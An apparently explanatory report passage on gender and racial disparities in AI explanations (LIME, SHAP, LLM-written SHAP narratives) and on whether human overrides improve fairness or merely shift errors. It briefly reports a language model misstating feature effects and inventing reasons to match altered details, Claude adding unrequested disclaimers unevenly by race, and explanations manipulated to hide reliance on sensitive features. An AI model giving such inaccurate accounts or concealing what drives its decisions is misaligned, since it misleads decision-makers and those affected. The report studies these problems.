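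On real income data with equal numbers of men and women, Mhasawade and colleagues found fidelity gaps of 7 to 8 points for neural networks. Balagopalan and colleagues had found a gap of 20.6 points with the same dataset and a similar kind of model. The size of the gap evidently depends on the model's details and on how a developer sets up LIME, so an organisation would have to measure it for its own system.

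Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) extended the question to text in *Gender Bias in Explainability*. They applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to five language models and scored the explanations on seven measures, such as fidelity and how much they changed when the input changed slightly. Of 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% had a significant gender gap. In 54.8%, the gap was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a small effect.

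Many of these tests used pairs of sentences that were identical except for words such as "he" and "she", and the model's task was to identify the gender. Gaps were less common when gender mattered less to the prediction. They persisted when Dhaini and colleagues trained models from scratch on the balanced pairs, which they take as evidence that the explanation methods contribute to the problem.

That conclusion is uncertain, because a model can treat men and women differently even after balanced training. It might label a sentence male if it contains male words and female otherwise. Deleting "he" would then change the label, but deleting "she" would not. The explanations would therefore get different scores for male and female sentences even if they described the model correctly.

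Explanations can also be made to hide a model's reliance on sensitive features, as research that Popoola and Sheppard review has shown.

### When a language model puts SHAP values into words

Some developers now use large language models to turn SHAP values into prose, because many people find the numbers hard to interpret. This adds another step at which an explanation can go wrong. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, November 2026) tested this step with five language models and four datasets, covering German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and law school applicants.

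The researchers took 100 people from each dataset for whom a predictive model had recommended an unfavourable decision, such as refusing a loan. The predictive models did not use protected characteristics. Each language model received a person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, then wrote an explanation. The details sometimes included characteristics such as sex, race or age. In other cases, the researchers withheld these or changed one, for example by labelling a girl as a boy.

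Van den Bulck and colleagues compared the texts on three measures: faithfulness to the SHAP values, coverage of the person's features, and sentiment (the balance of positive and negative words). They found significant disparities on each measure, in each dataset and with each language model, but not in every combination of the three.

The faithfulness errors usually occurred because the models described the effect a feature would be expected to have instead of its actual effect. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but in 37 of 39 cases GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against them. More women than men were in this range, so the model gave the correct direction of the most important feature's effect for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, made few such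 errors and had no significant faithfulness disparities.

The texts did differ between groups on other measures. Claude added a note to 38% of its texts for non-white law applicants, and 12% of those for white applicants, saying that race and gender had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10%. The notes took up part of each text's 250-word limit. When Claude was given non-white applicants' race, its texts mentioned 14.7% of their secondary features (those outside the top three), compared with 28.0% when it was not. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than girls, and relabelling girls as boys removed the difference.

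Withholding protected characteristics removed most of the disparities in coverage and sentiment. It did not fix the disparities in faithfulness, because the features that triggered the errors were still present and more common in some groups. It also made some errors worse. In the Saudi data, GPT-4o mini stated women's details correctly 95.6% of the time with their protected characteristics and 84.2% without them. The model sometimes replaced a real detail with a more typical one and invented a reason to match.

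Only the two most expensive models, with protected characteristics withheld, showed no significant disparities between groups. With 100 people per dataset, smaller differences could have gone unnoticed.

The texts are addressed to the people affected by a decision, but an employer could also give them to the manager who makes it. If the manager read that a woman's experience had counted against her when it had actually counted in her favour, they would have less reason to question the recommendation, unless the claim seemed odd enough to check.

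### Whether unequal explanations lead to unequal decisions

Balagopalan and colleagues simulated the effect of a fidelity gap on law-school admissions. An imaginary admissions officer saw a prediction of whether each applicant would pass the bar exam, along with an explanation. The researchers set the chance that the officer would decide correctly.

| | Faithful explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
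| Model right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

The figures for faithful explanations came from an experiment in which people used LIME to judge the sentiment of beer reviews. The researchers assumed the figures for poor explanations. They kept average fidelity at 85% and varied the fidelity for men and women by up to 15 points from that average. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in the accuracy of decisions about men and women. Balagopalan and colleagues estimate that the unequal explanations would lead to wrong decisions for more than 200 of 60,000 applicants a year.

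The effect is small. If the model is right 95% of the time, the officer's accuracy is 91.4% with faithful explanations and 88.9% with poor ones. Even if explanations had 100% fidelity for one sex and 70% for the other, accuracy would differ by less than one percentage point.

The harm in the simulation arises because poor explanations make the officer more likely to override the model when it is right, which is a different source of harm than in the branch example. Poor explanations also make the officer slightly better at catching the model's mistakes. With these numbers, the group with worse explanations would get better decisions if the model were right less than about 52% of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on assumptions about how people respond to poor explanations, which Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge would need testing with real users.

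None of these studies tested whether people correct more mistakes for the group with better explanations. If the biography experiment is typical, any difference would be small, because even faithful LIME highlights did not help participants tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

Unequal fidelity could still affect decisions by changing how often people override the model. Participants in the biography experiment overrode it more often when the explanation highlighted gendered words than when it highlighted task-relevant ones. If LIME revealed a model's use of gendered words in men's biographies but missed it in women's, reviewers might override recommendations about men more often than those about women, whether or not the recommendations were wrong.

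## Does a smaller disparity count as success if judgement has not improved?

A disparity in errors can shrink because people catch more of the AI's mistakes about the group that was worse off. It can also shrink because people override right and wrong recommendations alike, which redistributes mistakes until the groups have similar error rates. The second explanation seems to fit the biography experiment better, since gendered highlights halved the gap among professors without making people more accurate. Whether that counts as a success depends partly on values and partly on what each experiment measured.

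### Catching mistakes and moving them

Suppose an AI classifies 400 people as professors or teachers, with 100 women and 100 men in each occupation. It mislabels 40 female professors and 20 male professors as teachers. It also mislabels 50 male teachers as professors, but labels all the female teachers correctly.

A suspicious reader sees words such as "she" highlighted and starts to doubt the AI whenever it calls a woman a teacher. Of the 140 women the AI calls teachers, 40 are professors and 100 are teachers. The reader can't tell which are which and overrides half of the recommendations in each group, for a total of 70, of which 20 were wrong and 50 were right. A discerning reader also overrides 70 recommendations, but only wrong ones, 20 about women who are professors and 50 about men who are teachers.

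| Errors | AI alone | Suspicious reader | Discerning reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women professors called teachers | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Men professors called teachers | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Women teachers called professors | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Men teachers called professors | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Total errors** | **110** | **140** | **40** |
| Gap among professors | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Gap among teachers | 50 points | 0 | 0 |

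Both readers remove the two disparities with the same number of overrides, but one makes 30 more errors than the AI alone and the other makes 70 fewer.

Subtracting the share of right recommendations that a reader overrides from the share of wrong ones distinguishes discernment from suspicion. The suspicious reader overrides 18% of the AI's wrong recommendations and 17% of its right ones, a difference of one point. The discerning reader overrides 64% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, a difference of 64 points. Participants in the biography experiment did better than the suspicious reader, with differences of 14 to 19 points, but the largest difference occurred when they saw no highlights.

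### Why equal burdens might be enough

Schoeffer and colleagues describe the goal in the biography task as minimising disparities in errors, "so as to equalize the burden of being misclassified". A recruiter looking for professors may never contact a woman professor whom the system has listed as a teacher. The AI alone makes this error twice as often for women professors as for men. After the suspicious reader's overrides, the error is equally common for both. Someone who cares about how the burden is distributed can call that an improvement, even though the reader cannot tell which women are professors.

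Some cases are also too ambiguous for anyone to judge reliably. If some errors are unavoidable, someone still has to decide who should bear them, and accuracy doesn't settle that.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Schoeffer and colleagues assume that professors have higher status than teachers, so they call mistaking a professor for a teacher a demotion and the opposite mistake a promotion. The suspicious reader prevents 20 demotions and causes 50 promotions, which reduces total harm if a demotion does more than two and a half times as much harm as a promotion. It might if the recruiter is filling a professorship, because a professor who goes unnoticed loses an opportunity, while a teacher who receives an irrelevant advertisement loses very little. But if the recruiter is hiring teachers, the 50 women mistaken for professors go unnoticed.

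### Why the gain might be an accident

The suspicious reader set out to protect women, but all of this reader's new errors are about women whom the AI had judged correctly. Errors about women rise from 40 to 70 out of 200, which makes the groups equal because errors about men stay at 70.

The result also depends on the AI having the bias that the reader suspects. Suppose instead that the AI treats the groups alike, misclassifying 30 professors and 20 teachers of each sex. The reader again overrides half of the recommendations that call a woman a teacher. Now 15 women and 30 men are misclassified among the professors, and 60 women and 20 men among the teachers. The reader has created disparities of 15 and 40 points where there were none, and raised the number of errors from 100 to 125.

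In the biography experiment, the gain also reversed when the highlighted words looked relevant to the job. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish a disparity that shrinks because people correct mistakes from one that shrinks because errors shift. They add that the difference matters for policy because lawmakers and employers often let people override an AI, expecting them to correct its mistakes.

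An organisation can deliberately shift errors between groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain that standard methods for equalising a model's results across groups tend to change the predictions the model is least confident about, because changing these reduces accuracy the least. A reader who overrides half of the recommendations about women regardless of the evidence will also reverse some that were almost certainly right.

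So the equal-burdens view can justify the result in the biography experiment, but it gives little support for using explanations to achieve it. An employer that knew which group was worse off could often adjust the model instead of hoping that the highlighted words would provoke the right amount of suspicion.

### Equality by making a group worse off

The suspicious reader closes the gap among teachers by raising women's error rate to match men's. Half of the men are misclassified both before and after. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that it is common in fair machine learning.

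Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than white patients. Its developers can relabel some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", starting with the least certain predictions. More people then have unnecessary scans, but doctors miss fewer cancers. At some point, further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, the developers could close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk. Doctors would then miss more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient would be better off.

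Mittelstadt and colleagues give four reasons to reject that last step:

- It harms people needlessly where good performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine.
- It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, weakens solidarity between groups and can stigmatise.
- It wastes an opportunity to improve the position of disadvantaged groups, which is the purpose of equality law.
- It conflicts with several theories of justice, including those that give priority to the worst off and those that aim for everyone to have enough.

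Their objection applies where one group's loss does nothing to produce another's gain. The suspicious reader is a mixed case on that test. A reader who can't tell women professors from women teachers can't correctly classify 20 more professors without also misclassifying some teachers, so the errors about teachers do allow fewer mistakes about women professors. But the smaller gap among teachers benefits no one.

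The biography experiment fits the objection better. Gendered highlights narrowed the gap among professors partly because people misclassified more men. Classifying a woman correctly didn't require calling a male professor a teacher, so if that increase was real, it harmed men without helping women.

A single figure for the gap between groups does not show how the gap narrowed. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples for two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both examples reached parity partly by worsening results for the better-off group. The usual reports would not reveal this because they give only the difference between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite research by Zietlow and others in which most fairness methods for computer vision lowered the average rate of correct detection for every group.

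They accept gaps as a warning sign but propose a different target, a minimum standard for each group. For instance, an employer might require that no more than 30% of any group be misclassified. In the 400-person example, the AI exceeds that limit for women professors (40%) and men teachers (50%). The suspicious reader meets the limit for women professors but misclassifies 50% of each group of teachers. The discerning reader meets it for every group. Someone still has to choose the limit, and two groups' error rates could differ by 29 points while both meet this one, so an employer would probably want to watch the gap as well.

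We also don't know how many people regard parity as the goal. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, recruited largely through technical and data-science networks, to rate imaginary systems for detecting cancer. In one question, separate models were 88% accurate for one racial group and 78% for the other. Participants rated a combined system that was 88% accurate for both groups, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%. When participants had no information about the separate models, or the separate models were equally accurate, they preferred equal accuracy. When they could see that the separate models differed in accuracy, they tended to rate combined systems that kept the difference as fairer. Opinions about imaginary systems don't determine what is fair, but these suggest that many people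 care about why a gap exists as well as how large it is.

### What each experiment compared

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some decided alone. Others received recommendations from either a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality or a "fair" AI that did not. The recommendations came with LIME weights beside each of the applicant's characteristics.

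| Experiment | Explanation | Fairness measure | Baseline | Participants | Pay | Was fairness mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoeffer and colleagues (biographies) | LIME word highlights | Gaps in error rates between men and women | Same recommendations, no highlights | 600 lay people | Hourly rate plus £0.05 per correct answer | Only after the task |
| Goyal and colleagues (loans) | Bar chart of each input's influence | Ratio of approval rates | Recommendations without charts; earlier round without disclosures | 350 lay people | About $15 an hour | Only between the two rounds |
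| Wang and colleagues (rentals) | SHAP colouring | Gap in bids as a share of the budget | Predictions without SHAP; no AI | 459 lay people | $2 plus a bonus for low bids that succeeded | Not reported, but the experimenters pointed out a change in the host's race |
| Daish and colleagues (parole) | Chart of simulated ethnic bias | Average of each person's gaps in accuracy, denials and errors | Same participants with unexplained AI, and with no AI | 48 lay people | £11.54 an hour | Yes, in the chart and an introductory video |
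| Gaudeul and colleagues (hiring and lending) | LIME weights as plus and minus signs | Effect of gender and nationality on choices | No AI; no group had AI without LIME | 1,411 professionals | Depended on how a chosen applicant performed | Yes, before the choices |

Nobody in these five experiments earned more by treating groups equally. Where pay depended on results, it rewarded correct answers, profitable bids or productive applicants. The experiments therefore show what people do about fairness when it is at best a side concern. That may be realistic for many workplaces, but the experiments don't show what people could do if equality were part of the job.

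A gap of 11 points in the parole experiment is also hard to compare with one of 10 points in the biography experiment, because the two experiments measured different quantities. Schoeffer and colleagues combined everyone's decisions and then calculated the gap. Daish and colleagues calculated an absolute gap for each person and then took the average, so that opposite biases would not cancel out. If one participant favours women by 25 points and another favours men by 25 points, the combined gap is zero and the average absolute gap is 25.

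### The same decisions under different measures

The published error rates from the biography experiment are enough to calculate two other fairness measures, and the choice between them changes the result.

| Measure | No explanation | Task-relevant highlights | Gendered highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in error rates | 19 points | 22 points | 13 points |
| Rate of being called a professor, women ÷ men | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
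| Gap in accuracy | Under 1 point | 2 points, favouring men | 3 points, favouring women |

Gendered highlights produced the fairest decisions, whether measured by error rates or by the ratio of favourable decisions. That ratio passed the four-fifths threshold only with gendered highlights. But if fairness means being equally accurate about men and women, as in one of the parole experiment's measures, decisions were fairest with no explanation and least fair with gendered highlights. People without explanations made about as many mistakes about men as about women, although the mistakes were of different kinds. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be chance, but a researcher who had chosen this measure in advance would have found no disparity to correct.

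Bid gaps raise a different problem, because they can conflict with the rate of successful bookings as a measure of fairness. Among matched listings in the rental data, Black hosts asked for about $135 a night and white hosts about $162. Suppose a participant with a $200 budget bids $150 for one listing at each of these prices. The bid gap is zero, but only the Black host gets a booking. If the participant instead bids each host's asking price, both hosts get bookings, but the bid gap is about −0.14, which looks like discrimination against Black hosts.

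The bid gap may still be the right measure. Black hosts may ask for less because guests have discriminated against them, and someone who matches their prices then profits from that discrimination. But the finding that SHAP increased unfairness depends on treating equal bids as fair, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often bids succeeded for each group.

In the loan experiment, Goyal and colleagues relied on demographic parity alone, and they note that other researchers consider it an insufficient definition of fairness. Separate error rates for men and women could have supported or complicated their conclusion.

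A measure of decision quality, like a measure of fairness, can improve when judgement hasn't. A larger share of parole denials were correct with the bias chart, which Daish and colleagues count as better performance, but reviewers could produce that result by being more lenient, without being more accurate. If there are 100 candidates who would reoffend and 100 who wouldn't, a reviewer who denies parole to 60 of the reoffenders and 40 of the others is right in 60% of all cases and 60% of denials. A more lenient reviewer who denies parole to 35 and 15 is also right in 60% of all cases, but in 70% of denials. The second reviewer releases 25 more people who would reoffend and 25 more who wouldn't, which some communities might prefer but which isn't better judgement.

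### Lay participants and accountable professionals

Four of the five experiments used lay people in short online sessions. Participants spent about 10 to 13 minutes on the biography study, and half of the rental participants finished in under 16 minutes. The stakes were also small, as a bid that earned $35 in the rental game added about 18 cents to the participant's pay. Nobody had to justify a decision to a manager, an auditor or the person it affected.

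Unlike the rental participants, professionals can also learn from results over time. Wang and colleagues caution that few of their participants were Black, and that using a biased system for months may affect people differently from a short online session.

People's general trust in AI may also matter. In the loan experiment, participants who already trusted AI more tended to make less equal decisions, although disclosures weakened this pattern. A bank's staff could trust AI more or less than people who take online surveys do.

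The hiring and lending experiment gives some reason for caution about expertise. Gaudeul and colleagues told the professionals that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and showed them that it favoured men and Germans, but they were still as likely to follow its advice as the fair AI's. Those who used the fair AI showed less gender bias, but just as much bias by nationality. When reviewers overrode the fair AI, they sometimes moved decisions towards their own preferences. In its summary of the research, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

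The result is evidence about oversight more than about LIME. Everyone who had an AI also saw LIME weights, so we can't tell whether the weights helped, did harm or made no difference. The applicants were real people from an earlier stage of the study, but they were solving sums or playing an investment game, which tests little of what a recruiter knows. Participants may also have earned more by following the generic AI, since they were rewarded for choosing productive or trustworthy applicants. The generic AI was about 91% accurate in the researchers' own checks, compared with about 85% for the fair one.

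Accountability could lead recruiters to follow a discriminatory model or to question it, depending on what they are accountable for. In interviews with 13 volunteers and in workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A recruiter who is accountable for the performance of new staff has a reason to follow an accurate but discriminatory model. If the recruiter is also accountable for the rejection rates of qualified women, they have a reason to question the model, but they may not be able to tell which rejections are wrong.

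The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had those means, such as phone calls and case records, but no feature-based explanations. The HR and banking professionals had explanations, but there was no comparison group without them. None of these studies randomly gave accountable professionals the same recommendations with and without LIME or SHAP and then counted errors separately for each group. The arithmetic of shifting errors is the same whoever makes the decisions, but no one has measured how often professionals would shift errors and how often they would correct them.
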